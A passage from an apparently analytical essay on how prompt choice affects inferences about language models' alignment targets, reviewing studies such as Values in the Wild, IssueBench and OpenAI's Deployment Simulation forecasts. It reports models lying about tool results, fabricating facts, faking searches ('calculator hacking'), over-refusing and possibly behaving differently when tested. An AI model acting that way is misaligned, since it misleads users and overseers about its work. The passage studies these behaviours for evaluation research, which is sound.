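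She could add another condition, "unless the third party is a large company", which would raise the fit on harmful requests from 0.90 to 0.975. She might then find that the model treats banks differently from supermarkets, and add a condition for that too. A target with one condition for every prompt, each calling for whatever the model usually does there, would fit any model. But it would be useless as a description of what the model is aiming at, because it would only list the model's behaviour.

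Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general result of this kind about what an observer can learn about a person's wants from her actions. In their model, behaviour has two hidden causes. A *reward function* assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a *planner* turns the reward function into actions, with whatever mistakes and biases the person has. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. This is true because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always outputs the behaviour in question.

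Someone who eats chocolate every day may therefore love chocolate and be good at getting what she wants, or hate it and be consistently bad at getting what she wants. Watching her for longer doesn't show which is true, since the result holds even for an observer who knows what she would do in every situation.

A match score avoids this problem by assuming that the model is competent at whatever it is trying to do, since a response counts towards a target only if the target calls for that response. Without that assumption, another description fits the invented model as well as $C$ does. The model may serve everyone's welfare on every request but treat adults as the best judges of their own good. Such a model would refuse to write the fake reviews and would write the resignation letter without comment.

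The usual remedy for overfitting is to prefer simpler explanations. This helps against long lists of exceptions, since most analysts would prefer one sentence that accounts for about 95% of a model's responses to a thousand conditions that account for all of them. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity isn't enough. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, and they require the explanation to reproduce the behaviour exactly. Any such explanation must contain all the information in the behaviour, so one that adds almost nothing to this is among the simplest available. An example is a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for everything else.

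Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. A planner that pursues a reward behaves the same as one that avoids the opposite reward, and the second program is hardly any longer. Program length also depends on the programming language. Similarly, the length of a target stated in English depends on how much its words already cover. "Unless third parties are harmed" is short only because "harmed" covers many cases.

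Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need *normative assumptions*, their term for assumptions about what people are likely to want and how rational they are. Observation alone can't supply these. For language models, one such assumption might be that a model that can explain why an action is harmful doesn't usually cause that harm by mistake. This is plausible, but an analyst who relies on it should state it as an extra premise.

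Testing predictions on new prompts is a stronger check than simplicity, at least for conditions that the analyst invented to fit the data. She writes the conditions using one set of prompts and scores the target on another. If the exception for large companies came from two requests in the first set, she can use fifty new requests about companies to check whether it was a coincidence. The target with one condition per prompt fails immediately because it has no condition for a new prompt.

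New prompts can also help separate explanations that fit the old prompts equally well. Suppose the man who wants the resignation letter adds that he has sent two such letters before and regretted both by morning. If the model serves his welfare and had only assumed that he knew best, this should make it more likely to bring up the rent. If it has the conditional target, it should still simply write the letter, because he is still the only person at risk. The test isn't conclusive, since a model that serves his welfare might also write the letter if it trusts people's judgement strongly enough.

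### Why ordinary use reveals so little

For this check to work, the new prompts have to be ones on which the candidate targets disagree, and a random sample of ordinary use may contain very few. With the everyday weights above, 1,000 sampled prompts would include about 970 routine requests, 25 unwise ones and 5 harmful ones. The number of harmful requests would itself vary from sample to sample, usually between 1 and 10. A sample of 100 prompts would have a 61% chance of containing none. (How common such conflicts are in actual use is a separate, empirical question.)

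Suppose the analyst takes one reply to each of the 1,000 prompts. About 24 of the 30 replies to conflict prompts will match $I$, and about 6 will match $W$. The gap is 1.9 percentage points with a 95% margin of error of about 1.1, which is enough to establish that $I$ leads $W$ in this population.

$I$ and $C$ differ only on the five harmful requests. That difference matters a good deal to the restaurant across the road, but this evidence is not enough to choose between the two targets. The expected gap is 0.4 points, and the margin of error is about the same size. Even if the model refused all five requests, that would be weak evidence, because a fair coin lands the same way five times in a row about once in 16 tries.

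In the everyday population, $I$ scores 0.975, nearly all of it from replies to routine requests, which match $W$ and $C$ just as well. About 25 replies in 1,000 don't match $I$, and about 19 of those are ordinary mistakes on routine requests, such as a missed typo.

With a gap this small, a slight bias in the judge could also decide the result. If the judge passed 2% more of the routine replies under $W$ than under $I$, the score for $W$ would rise by about 1.9 points, which would eliminate the lead for $I$.

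An analyst would need to collect about 40,000 everyday prompts to see 200 harmful requests. She could instead write 200 herself and estimate the model's probability of refusing to within about 4 percentage points, provided that hers resemble the ones people really send. Hait distinguishes the weights that define what an analyst wants to estimate from the probabilities with which she samples each stratum. The analyst can therefore sample harmful requests heavily and still report a score that weights each stratum by its share of everyday prompts.

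### Different conflicts for different targets

The analyst needs both kinds of conflict prompt, harmful requests and unwise requests, to find that $C$ fits better than $W$ or $I$. If she tests only harmful requests, $W$ and $C$ both score 0.90, and adding more harmful requests won't separate them. If she tests only unwise requests, $I$ and $C$ both score 0.95.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, analysed this kind of ambiguity in detail for reward functions. Unlike Armstrong and Mindermann, they assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions, for example by always choosing the best available one. Even then, many reward functions usually fit the data, even if the data are unlimited. If the agent always acts optimally, its behaviour leaves the reward almost unconstrained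 in situations it never enters. Similarly, a test does little to constrain a model's target in a stratum that has no weight in the test.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two sources of data reduces the ambiguity when each rules out possibilities that the other leaves open. Harmful and unwise requests complement each other in this way, but two batches of fake-review requests from different restaurant owners probably would not.

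Santos-Grueiro (2026) concludes in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that if a language model's behaviour can depend on signs that it is being tested, passing a finite set of behavioural tests shows only that the model belongs to a class of models that would all pass. Models in that class may behave differently outside the tests.

This ambiguity is sometimes harmless. Skalse and colleagues point out that an observer doesn't need to identify the true reward function if all the candidates lead to the same outcome in the intended application. If a program only corrects spelling, its owner has no practical reason to find out whether the model inside it serves $I$, $W$ or $C$, because all three require the same corrections.

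That could change if the owner lets the program write and post reviews as well. Skalse and colleagues show that a reward function inferred in one environment can be essentially unconstrained wherever a new environment works differently, even if the two are mostly alike. Their theorem concerns rewards that depend on what happens after an action, so it doesn't apply directly to match scores. But the owner is in a similar position, because her records of corrected spelling contain no evidence about whether the model would write the ten fake reviews.

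## Do published measurements change when the prompts change?

The restaurant and resignation examples used invented numbers, so they show that changing the prompts can alter a model's apparent target, but not how often this happens. Published studies of real models give some idea of how often it happens, but most of them measured something other than a target, such as correct answers, expressed values, political stances or faults. Applying their results to alignment targets therefore requires a further inference.

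New prompts can change a model's score, the ranking of several models, or the target that best fits a model, and any of these can change without the others. In this table, Model A is the invented model from the earlier example, and Model B is a second invented model.

| Model and target | Everyday prompts | Red-team prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, instruction target | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| Model A, welfare target | 0.96 | 0.73 |
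| Model B, instruction target | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Model B, welfare target | 0.93 | 0.60 |

Every score is lower on the red-team prompts, and A still beats B for either target. But the best-fitting target switches from instructions to welfare for both models. So we can't tell from a stable ranking or a large drop in scores alone whether the target has changed.

### Reweighting answers that already exist

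The easiest way to test whether a measurement depends on the prompts is to keep a model's answers and change only the weights on the prompts. Ailem and colleagues did this in 2024 with four benchmarks: ANLI (judging whether one statement follows from another), HellaSwag (choosing what probably happens next), CommonsenseQA, and CNN/Daily Mail (summarizing news stories). The models they tested, such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, are now outdated.

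They drew 100,000 sets of weights at random for each benchmark. A model's score could change by up to 10% on the first three benchmarks and by up to 3% on the summaries. On ANLI, the top two models swapped places in about half of the draws, while on the summaries almost no pair of models ever swapped places.

The total range of about 10 points on ANLI is roughly what random weights would produce on any test of this size. Random weights on 1,200 prompts mostly average out, so no kind of prompt gets much more than its usual share. They typically change a pass-or-fail score by about Miller's standard error, which is 1.4 points here for a score of 50%. The most extreme of 100,000 draws would then be around 6 points from the ordinary score. The average gap between two models over all the draws also equals their ordinary gap, so two models that swap places in half of the draws must have been almost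 tied to begin with.

Random weights, then, reveal which rankings are too close to call, but they tell us little about populations that concentrate on one kind of prompt. Ailem and colleagues' other tests are more informative about those. They grouped prompts that the models tended to get right or wrong together, and then either kept one prompt per group or weighted each prompt by its distance from the centre of its group. Some models moved by as many as five places. (Keeping one prompt per group leaves a much smaller test, so some of that movement may be noise.)

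They also built up each benchmark from a single prompt, each time adding the prompt least similar to those already chosen. On the first 400 ANLI prompts selected this way, every model scored about 50%. Adding prompts in random order gave roughly the usual scores throughout. So choosing a third of the benchmark by dissimilarity was enough to hide nearly all the differences between the models.

You can't always tell which prompts belong together by reading them. In ANLI, the people who wrote the questions also noted why a model went wrong, for example because it couldn't add up two losses. Prompts with similar notes tended to produce similar patterns of right and wrong answers across models, but prompts with similar text did not. If the same is true of alignment targets, stratifying prompts by topic could miss the divisions that matter.

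### Everyday conversations and manufactured conflicts

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, studied the values that a deployed model expresses, which is closer to the subject of targets. They randomly sampled 700,000 conversations from one week of February 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, where 91% of the sampled conversations involved Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They kept the 308,210 conversations in which the replies relied more on judgement than on facts, and had a Claude model list the values in each one. They counted as a value any consideration about what matters that seemed to guide a reply, whether or not the reply stated it.

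Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of these conversations, professionalism in 22.9% and transparency in 17.4%. Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28.2% of conversations and strongly resisted them in 3.0%. It resisted mostly when users wanted harmful or explicit material, such as hacking techniques, and expressed values like rule-breaking and moral nihilism. Its replies in those conversations disproportionately expressed values like ethical boundaries and harm prevention.

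Even the 3.0% rate of strong resistance depends on which conversations are counted, though Claude's replies stay the same. In 35.7% of the sample, the user expressed no values that Claude could support or resist. Excluding those conversations raises the rate to 4.7%. Restoring the factual conversations that Huang and colleagues had removed would instead lower the 3.0% to about 1.3%, if none of them contained strong resistance.

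An analyst who looked at the whole sample would probably conclude that Claude serves its users, while one who looked only at the cases of strong resistance, from the same week of conversations, would conclude that it prevents harm. These conclusions are compatible if the target is conditional, like the one that fitted the invented model in every stratum, but the overall percentages don't show such a condition.

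Supportive conversations are also weak evidence of a model's aims. When a user had expressed a value, Claude's reply expressed the same value 20.1% of the time if it supported the user and 1.2% of the time if it strongly resisted. If someone asks for an authentic-sounding cover letter and Claude's reply shows a concern for authenticity, Claude may value authenticity or may be giving the person what they asked for. Huang and colleagues observe that values are easiest to see when the model resists. They acknowledge that the Claude model that extracted the values may be predisposed to find helpfulness in Claude's replies, though human reviewers judged 98.8% of the extracted values accurate.

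Zhang and colleagues, who wrote the cloud-savings request, drew 150,000 random pairs of values from Huang and colleagues' list of 3,307. They had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. They then added versions in which the user clearly favours one value, making over 410,000 requests in all.

Drawing pairs of values at random greatly changes how much each value counts. The five most common values account for nearly 24% of all the values that Huang and colleagues recorded. But if every value on the list is equally likely to be drawn, filial piety, which is rare in real conversations, counts as much as helpfulness, and only about 3 pairs in 1,000 include any of the five.

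Zhang and colleagues collected replies from twelve models and rated each reply from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. They then selected the 43,960 requests on which the ratings varied most between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with these requests less than 10% of the time.

This result isn't directly comparable with the 3.0%, so the two don't show that the same model almost always cooperates in everyday use and almost never does in conflicts. Resisting a user's values is different from declining a request, since Claude can write what someone asks for while questioning their priorities. The selection of requests also depended on the models' own replies, so a model that often refuses when the others comply helps create the disagreement that gets a request into the set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the two models whose replies most often differed from those of nearly all the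 other models, so its compliance rate is probably lower on this set than on manufactured conflicts in general.

A comparison within the study avoids both problems. Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 requests from each of three pools and had the same three judges decide whether five OpenAI models had complied with OpenAI's Model Spec.

| Pool of requests | All five models complied | None of the five complied |
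|---|---|---|
| All manufactured conflicts | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| Strong disagreement among the twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| Strong disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

This result measures compliance with the developer's written rules, which are one of the candidate targets. Only the choice of requests differs between the rows. The share of requests on which all five models complied with the rules fell by more than three quarters. Some of that fall is automatic, because five models that answer a request in very different ways are unlikely to all be following the rules.

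More varied replies don't explain the rise in the last column, because variation should make it more likely that at least one reply complies. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise largely to contradictions and ambiguities in the rules. For example, when a request for risky information may have a legitimate research purpose, answering it breaks a safety principle, and refusing it breaks the principle of assuming that the user has good intentions.

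If no possible reply satisfies the rules, then $A_T(x)$, the set of responses that the target calls for, is empty, and every model scores zero on that prompt. A test with many such prompts would give a low match score even to a model that tried hard to obey its developer. The analyst would have to remove those prompts, or decide which principle takes priority, before treating the low score as evidence for some other target.

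The two studies also describe Claude's values differently. Huang and colleagues found mainly helpfulness and professionalism, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that Claude models stood out for ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity in the manufactured conflicts. But Zhang and colleagues counted only the values that distinguished each model from the others. A value that all twelve models shared would not be counted, however strongly Claude held it. So the difference could come from the prompts, the counting method, or both.

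### Questionnaires and writing requests

Political opinions provide a better test of the prompts' effect, because researchers have put the same propositions to the same model in several formats. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) used the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents can agree or disagree, strongly or not, but can't be neutral. The test places them on a left–right economic scale and a libertarian–authoritarian social scale.

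Many of the ten models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, didn't pick an option unless instructed to. Without that instruction, three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers at all. Researchers had therefore added phrases that require a choice. Röttger and colleagues tried four, the most extreme of which claimed that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 chose an option with most of these phrases and GPT-4 hardly ever did, while the Llama 2 models answered when told to but stopped when the prompt mentioned a lost job. The resulting scores describe what a model chooses under pressure, which may not be a good guide to what it would write without it.

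Röttger and colleagues then asked the two models that answered most reliably, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, for a blog post, an opinion piece or something similar instead of a multiple-choice answer. The prompts still required a clear stance. GPT-3.5 changed from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 propositions and Mistral 7B on 23, and neither model changed in the opposite direction on any proposition.

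Both models also moved towards the right and the libertarian side of the test. The change in format had a large effect on the answers, but it may not have revealed different politics. All the reversals went from agreement to disagreement, so the direction of each one depended on how the test's writers had worded the proposition. A model that simply disagrees more when it writes at length would move to the right if most of the propositions it stopped agreeing with were left-wing.

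Rewording the multiple-choice question changed the models' scores but not the political label an analyst would give them. Across ten wordings, a model's most extreme positions were farther apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump were in 2020, yet GPT-3.5 and Mistral stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart throughout. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test on similar grounds, citing David Rozado's finding that models lean the same way across different questionnaires. That finding is reasonable evidence about questionnaires, but because they share a format, it doesn't show whether the lean persists in an essay. The paper accordingly limits its conclusions to positions on this test.

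Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, studied what models write when people ask for help with writing. They extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates from 1.77 million prompts in real chats. The templates keep the original misspellings, as in "write me a poeem about" followed by the issue. Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative framing, for example "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". They tested eight models from late 2024 on 1,000 of the templates, with five replies to each prompt. Another model rated each reply's stance on a five-point scale from entirely for to entirely against.

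The table counts the issues on which a single point of that scale, or refusal, made up at least half of the replies from GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model. It combines the two points on each side.

| Framing | For | Neutral | Against | Refusal | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 67 | 69 | 44 | 0 | 32 |
| Positive | 167 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 33 |
| Negative | 0 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 15 |

GPT-4o-mini takes a side on 111 issues under the neutral framing, so it might appear to be promoting opinions of its own, but under the other two framings it mostly writes what the user wants. Under the negative framing, all but 15 issues had a majority against, so the model must have switched from for to against on at least 52 of the 67 issues it favoured by default.

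With these counts we can compare two possible targets. One is the user's instructions, and the other is a rule that the model should always treat political issues even-handedly. Under the neutral framing, the user asks for no particular stance, so any stance follows the instructions, while the rule fits the majority of replies on only 69 issues. Under the positive framing the instructions fit on 167 issues and the rule on 6, and under the negative framing they fit on 197 and none. The instructions fit better under all three framings, so no reweighting of the framings can put the rule ahead. (These are counts of issues, which are cruder than match scores, but the gaps are wide.)

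Reweighting the issues could still matter for other pairs of targets. About 25 of the 212 issues concern crime or hateful ideology. Unlike "cryptocurrency regulation being good", an issue such as "racism being good" sets the user's instructions against moral values, so a test with only those 25 issues might well favour moral values. IssueBench takes its issues and wordings from real chats, but it is not a deployment-weighted sample, because it weights every issue equally even though some came from clusters of 15 prompts and others from clusters of up to 540.

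Some of GPT-4o-mini's default opinion persists when the framing changes. On issues where its replies to neutral requests were more one-sidedly positive, it less often wrote a one-sidedly negative text when asked for one (correlation −0.65). Röttger and colleagues count this as a bias because the user gets arguments they didn't ask for. Replies to neutral prompts therefore help predict replies to slanted ones, even where the majority stance reverses.

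The choice of model mattered much less than the framing. On the neutral framing, the most different pair of models averaged 0.02 on a scale from 0 (identical stances) to 1 (complete divergence). The main exceptions were two issues in Chinese politics, on which Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable or more neutral than the rest. Because the models were so similar, we would learn very little from ranking them.

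### The same dilemma with more context

Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested newer models in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, starting from Scherrer and colleagues' ambiguous moral dilemmas. In each dilemma, a model chooses between keeping and breaking a moral rule. Sauter and Schirmer wrote up to three variations of each of 302 dilemmas without changing the two available actions. The consequentialist variation states the good that breaking the rule would do, the emotional one describes the suffering it would relieve, and the relational one replaces a stranger with someone close, such as a family member.

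They gave 22 models the original dilemmas and the variations, 60 times each, and averaged the results over the three question forms and both orders of the options. In the original dilemmas, the median probability of breaking the rule was below 0.5 for 19 of the 22 models. The added context made nearly all the models more likely to break it, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points.

Suppose the two candidate targets are "keep the rule" and "break the rule when that does more good", and that breaking it does more good in every dilemma. Each reply then matches exactly one of them, so the two match scores add up to 1. If context raises the probability of breaking the rule by 10 points, the score for the second target rises by 10 points and the score for the first falls by 10. Which target scores higher changes only if the original probability was between 0.40 and 0.50. Many of the newer models had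 a median probability below 0.25, so a 10-point rise would change both of their scores but leave "keep the rule" ahead.

The ranking of the models probably changes little too. Sauter and Schirmer plotted each model's average with added context against its average without, and the points lay near a line with a slope close to 1. The average of a model that rarely broke the rule in the original dilemmas therefore shifted by about as much as that of a model that often did. Models with very different averages would stay in the same order, though models with similar averages could still swap places.

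How to interpret the shifts depends on the target. Smuggling an illegal medicine for your own child helps one sick person, just as smuggling it for a stranger does. Under an impartial concern for everyone's welfare, the choice should be the same in both cases, so a model that smuggles more readily for its "child" fits that target less well. But the shift might be correct for a target that includes special duties to one's family. The consequentialist variation mostly spells out benefits that the original already implied, so a model that took them into account the first time should give the same answer.

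Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. People's answers shifted most under the relational variation (12 points) and least under the consequentialist one (8 points), whereas most models shifted most under the consequentialist one. A model can agree with people on the original dilemmas without changing its answers where they do. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65% of the originals and OpenHermes, an older open model, on only 35%, but OpenHermes's shifts correlated more strongly with people's under two of the three variations. The correlations are based on only 20 dilemmas, so the order of the two models is uncertain. Still, an analyst who used only the originals to show that a model follows ordinary human judgement would have no evidence about how it responds to context.

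These answers are also only a model's statements about what it would do, and it might act differently if it had real access to a pharmacy's ordering system.

In *emergent misalignment*, further training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe this misbehaviour as broad but again uneven across the questions that researchers use to test for it. They could partly predict how well aligned a model's answers to a question would be after the narrow training from the internal activity that the question produced in the model beforehand.

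Part of the unevenness therefore comes from the questions themselves, and an average over a dozen of them can depend heavily on which dozen the researchers chose. Choosing questions after seeing which ones drew the worst answers would overstate the rate for the wider set. Researchers who report such a rate should say how they chose the questions, and ideally settle on the list before testing the model. A high rate on a few questions can still show that the narrow training changed something, provided the original model does not behave the same way on them.

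### A ranking that barely changed

The best evidence that a change of prompts may not matter comes from a comparison of two very different prompt sets. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) mainly wanted to predict how often OpenAI's models misbehave in real use. But they also took 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024, and collected new replies from 15 models made by four companies. GPT-5.4 Thinking then judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without being given a list of faults to look for.

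Sheahan and Carroll compared the results with published scores from Petri, an automated tool from Anthropic that generates long conversations designed to draw out deception, resistance to human oversight, self-preservation and other high-stakes misbehaviour. WildChat conversations are mostly short and ordinary. In the sample Sheahan and Carroll used, about two thirds had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

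Eleven models appeared in both sets of results, and their rankings were almost identical. Of the 55 pairs of models, 53 came in the same order. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly, was 0.973.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for why the WildChat and Petri rankings agree. WildChat may pick up a general safety tendency that also governs how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults, such as complying too readily, refusing at the wrong times or making up facts. In that case, both rankings would measure the same everyday faults, and their agreement would be weak evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. Ranking the models separately on Petri's rarest and most serious behaviours would help distinguish them, since only the first explanation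 predicts that those rankings would also match WildChat's.

A shared trend over time may also explain part of the agreement. Newer models do better in both sets of results, and two measures that improve with every generation will rank old and new models in a similar order even if they have little else in common. Comparing models released at about the same time would be a harder test of whether the measures agree. Sheahan and Carroll also had to infer the names of some models in the Petri results from their release dates, so a few matches could be wrong.

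They acknowledge that their judge, an OpenAI model, may have favoured other OpenAI models. When they used OpenAI's o3 as the judge instead, only 5 of the 105 pairs among the 15 models changed order. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this check can't rule out a preference that both judges share. The agreement with Petri is more reassuring, because the Petri results came from researchers at Anthropic. If only one of the rankings had strongly favoured OpenAI's models, the two would have agreed less.

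In many of the pairs that Sheahan and Carroll compared, especially those of an old model and a much newer one, one model may be better on nearly every kind of prompt. If so, no plausible reweighting of the prompts would change their order, unlike with the two models that were nearly tied on ANLI.

Even a perfectly stable ranking wouldn't identify the models' targets, because the judge recorded only whether a reply had any fault, not which target the fault suggests. Suppose one model writes the ten fake restaurant reviews, and another refuses to write even an honest review of a bad meal. If they make these mistakes equally often, they get the same score and rank. But the first mistake suggests a model that follows instructions too readily, and the second suggests one that is too cautious about harming third parties.

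## What does a sample of real use measure?

Researchers can take test prompts from a model's users instead of writing them. In a *deployment-weighted sample*, each kind of prompt appears as often as it does in real use, so researchers don't have to choose how much weight to give a request for a fake review relative to a request for a spelling correction. They still have to decide what counts as real use, and an unreleased model has no users to sample.

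An unreleased model has no users, so OpenAI reuses conversations that people had with the previous model, a method it calls Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on the GPT-5 series with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

### How Deployment Simulation works

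1. Sample user messages uniformly from recent conversations with the current model.
2. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and delete the rest.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, then fix a grader for each kind and measure how often it occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

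Suppose someone asked the old model for a resignation letter, then wrote "make it angrier". The new model receives the two requests and the old model's letter, and writes only the angrier version.

Let $Y$ be the old model, $X$ the new one, and $D_Y$ the population of prompts that people sent while $Y$ was in use. For one kind of misbehaviour, the forecast is

$$\sum_{x} D_Y(x)\, P\big(R_X(x) \in B(x)\big)$$

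where $R_X(x)$ is the new model's reply to $x$ and $B(x)$ is the set of replies that the grader flags. The rate after release has $D_X$, the prompts that people send to the new model, in place of $D_Y$. The forecast therefore needs a *linking assumption*, which is an assumption that lets a result on one prompt population support a claim about another. Here it is that people will go on sending much the same prompts. Many evaluations rely on some assumption of this kind without checking it, whereas step 5 is a check.

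Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of behaviour in GPT-5.4. Eleven were kinds of unacceptable content, such as hate, and most of the other nine were kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. The researchers forecast misbehaviour rates, and identifying an alignment target from those rates requires a further inference.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

OpenAI already had a test for some of these faults, called Challenging Prompts. It consists of prompts from real use that OpenAI chose because they had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that error rates on its current set are "not representative of average production traffic".

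Deployment Simulation and Challenging Prompts can be compared on nine kinds of content over three releases, which makes 27 cases. In 13 of them, the rate in real use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of those 13 cases, and Challenging Prompts in 7.

The difference comes from five cases, since on the other eight both methods were right or both were wrong. Three concern extremism, where no model failed on any challenging prompt, so Challenging Prompts couldn't predict a change in either direction. The other two concern help with violent wrongdoing. In the 14 cases where the real rate changed less, Deployment Simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times.

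One of the violent-wrongdoing cases is a real example of an order that depends on the prompts. As Williams and colleagues report, GPT-5.1 gave unsafe replies to 4.1% of the challenging prompts and GPT-5 to 1.8%, so GPT-5.1 looked worse. In real use it had the lower rate, at 19.7 per 100,000 replies against 35.2. Each model had its own users, so the fall could partly reflect a change in what people asked for, much as crude death rates partly reflect a population's ages. But the simulated rate fell too, from 26.1 to 14.3, which suggests that the models themselves differed. (If the challenging set is small, a few prompts could account for its result.)

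A cruder method, which forecasts that GPT-5.4 will misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 did, was harder to beat. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that Deployment Simulation would be more accurate, but the results did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of behaviour, but not on average. The table gives five of the forecasts, in flagged replies per 100,000.

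| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. Its forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had run a search, was 21 times too low and much worse than repeating the old rate. The method did better at discovering calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their automated search on a simulation of that release and concluded that it would have found the problem in time. Because this is one fairly common fault, the result is weak evidence about how many rarer ones the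 search would miss.

For behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the new rate better than the old rate did in 8 of 11 cases, compared with 3 of 9 for the rest. Large changes matter most when a company is deciding whether to release a model, but nobody knows in advance which rates will change a lot. Choosing the cases afterwards also biases the comparison against the old rate, because it is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in every case chosen.

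Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026. They revised them in April, after improving the simulation but before looking at the outcomes. They then found two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods, and correcting them made their own method look worse by comparison. After the corrections, the simulation's rates were closer to the outcomes than those from Challenging Prompts for 6 of 9 kinds of content (p = 0.047). They decline to call this a confirmation because they had already seen the results.

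OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. A behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 would typically get a forecast of about 15 or 7. The correlation between forecast and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.91, but a high correlation is easy to get here because the rates run from about 1 to several hundred per 100,000. Any method that predicts that invented facts are common and extremism is rare will get one.

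### Different prompts or a poor simulation?

A forecast can miss because people start sending different prompts, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in the product. To separate these, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations. That gives three rates for the same model:

- $a$, simulated on prompts from GPT-5.2's conversations
- $b$, simulated on prompts from GPT-5.4's conversations
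- $c$, observed in real use

The ratio $a/b$ isolates the change in prompts, because both rates come from the simulator. The ratio $b/c$ isolates the simulator's own error, because both rates come from GPT-5.4's prompts. Their product is $a/c$, the full error. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ were 8, 10 and 20 per 100,000, the forecast would be 2.5 times too low, with a factor of 1.25 from the prompts and 2 from the simulator. If $a$ were 20 instead, the two factors would cancel and the forecast would look perfect.

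The largest errors came mostly from the simulator. With a perfect simulator, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies through different software from the product's, a mismatch they say they have since fixed.

Comparing $a$ with $b$ also directly measures how one model's rates change when only the prompts change. The largest change was a factor of 2.5, which is modest, but both sets of prompts came from ChatGPT within a few months of each other. In the earlier invented example, harmful requests had to become between five and six times as common before the welfare target overtook the instruction target in everyday use, so a 2.5-fold increase in their share wouldn't have been enough.

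Tools make simulation harder. A coding agent may edit files or send requests over a network, and letting an unreleased model do that on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead uses another model to simulate the tools. In a trial on about 120,000 coding tasks from its own staff, a judge had to tell a real ending from a simulated one. At first, it mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original conversation, a copy of the code, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

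### A public substitute

Outsiders can't sample ChatGPT's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

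That is a fairly good result for conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that were already two or three years old. WildChat users had agreed to let researchers publish their chats in return for free access, so they may well have kept more sensitive matters out of them.

Sheahan and Carroll ran a similar comparison on five models, adding o3 and GPT-5, so their figures differ from those in the paper. They identified six behaviours closely tied to agentic work, in which a model uses tools and acts over many steps. Errors on these were about 37 times as large as on the others. That figure is an average of ratios, which one or two very large errors can raise substantially, so the typical gap may be smaller. WildChat did reproduce calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, even though that is one of the six behaviours.

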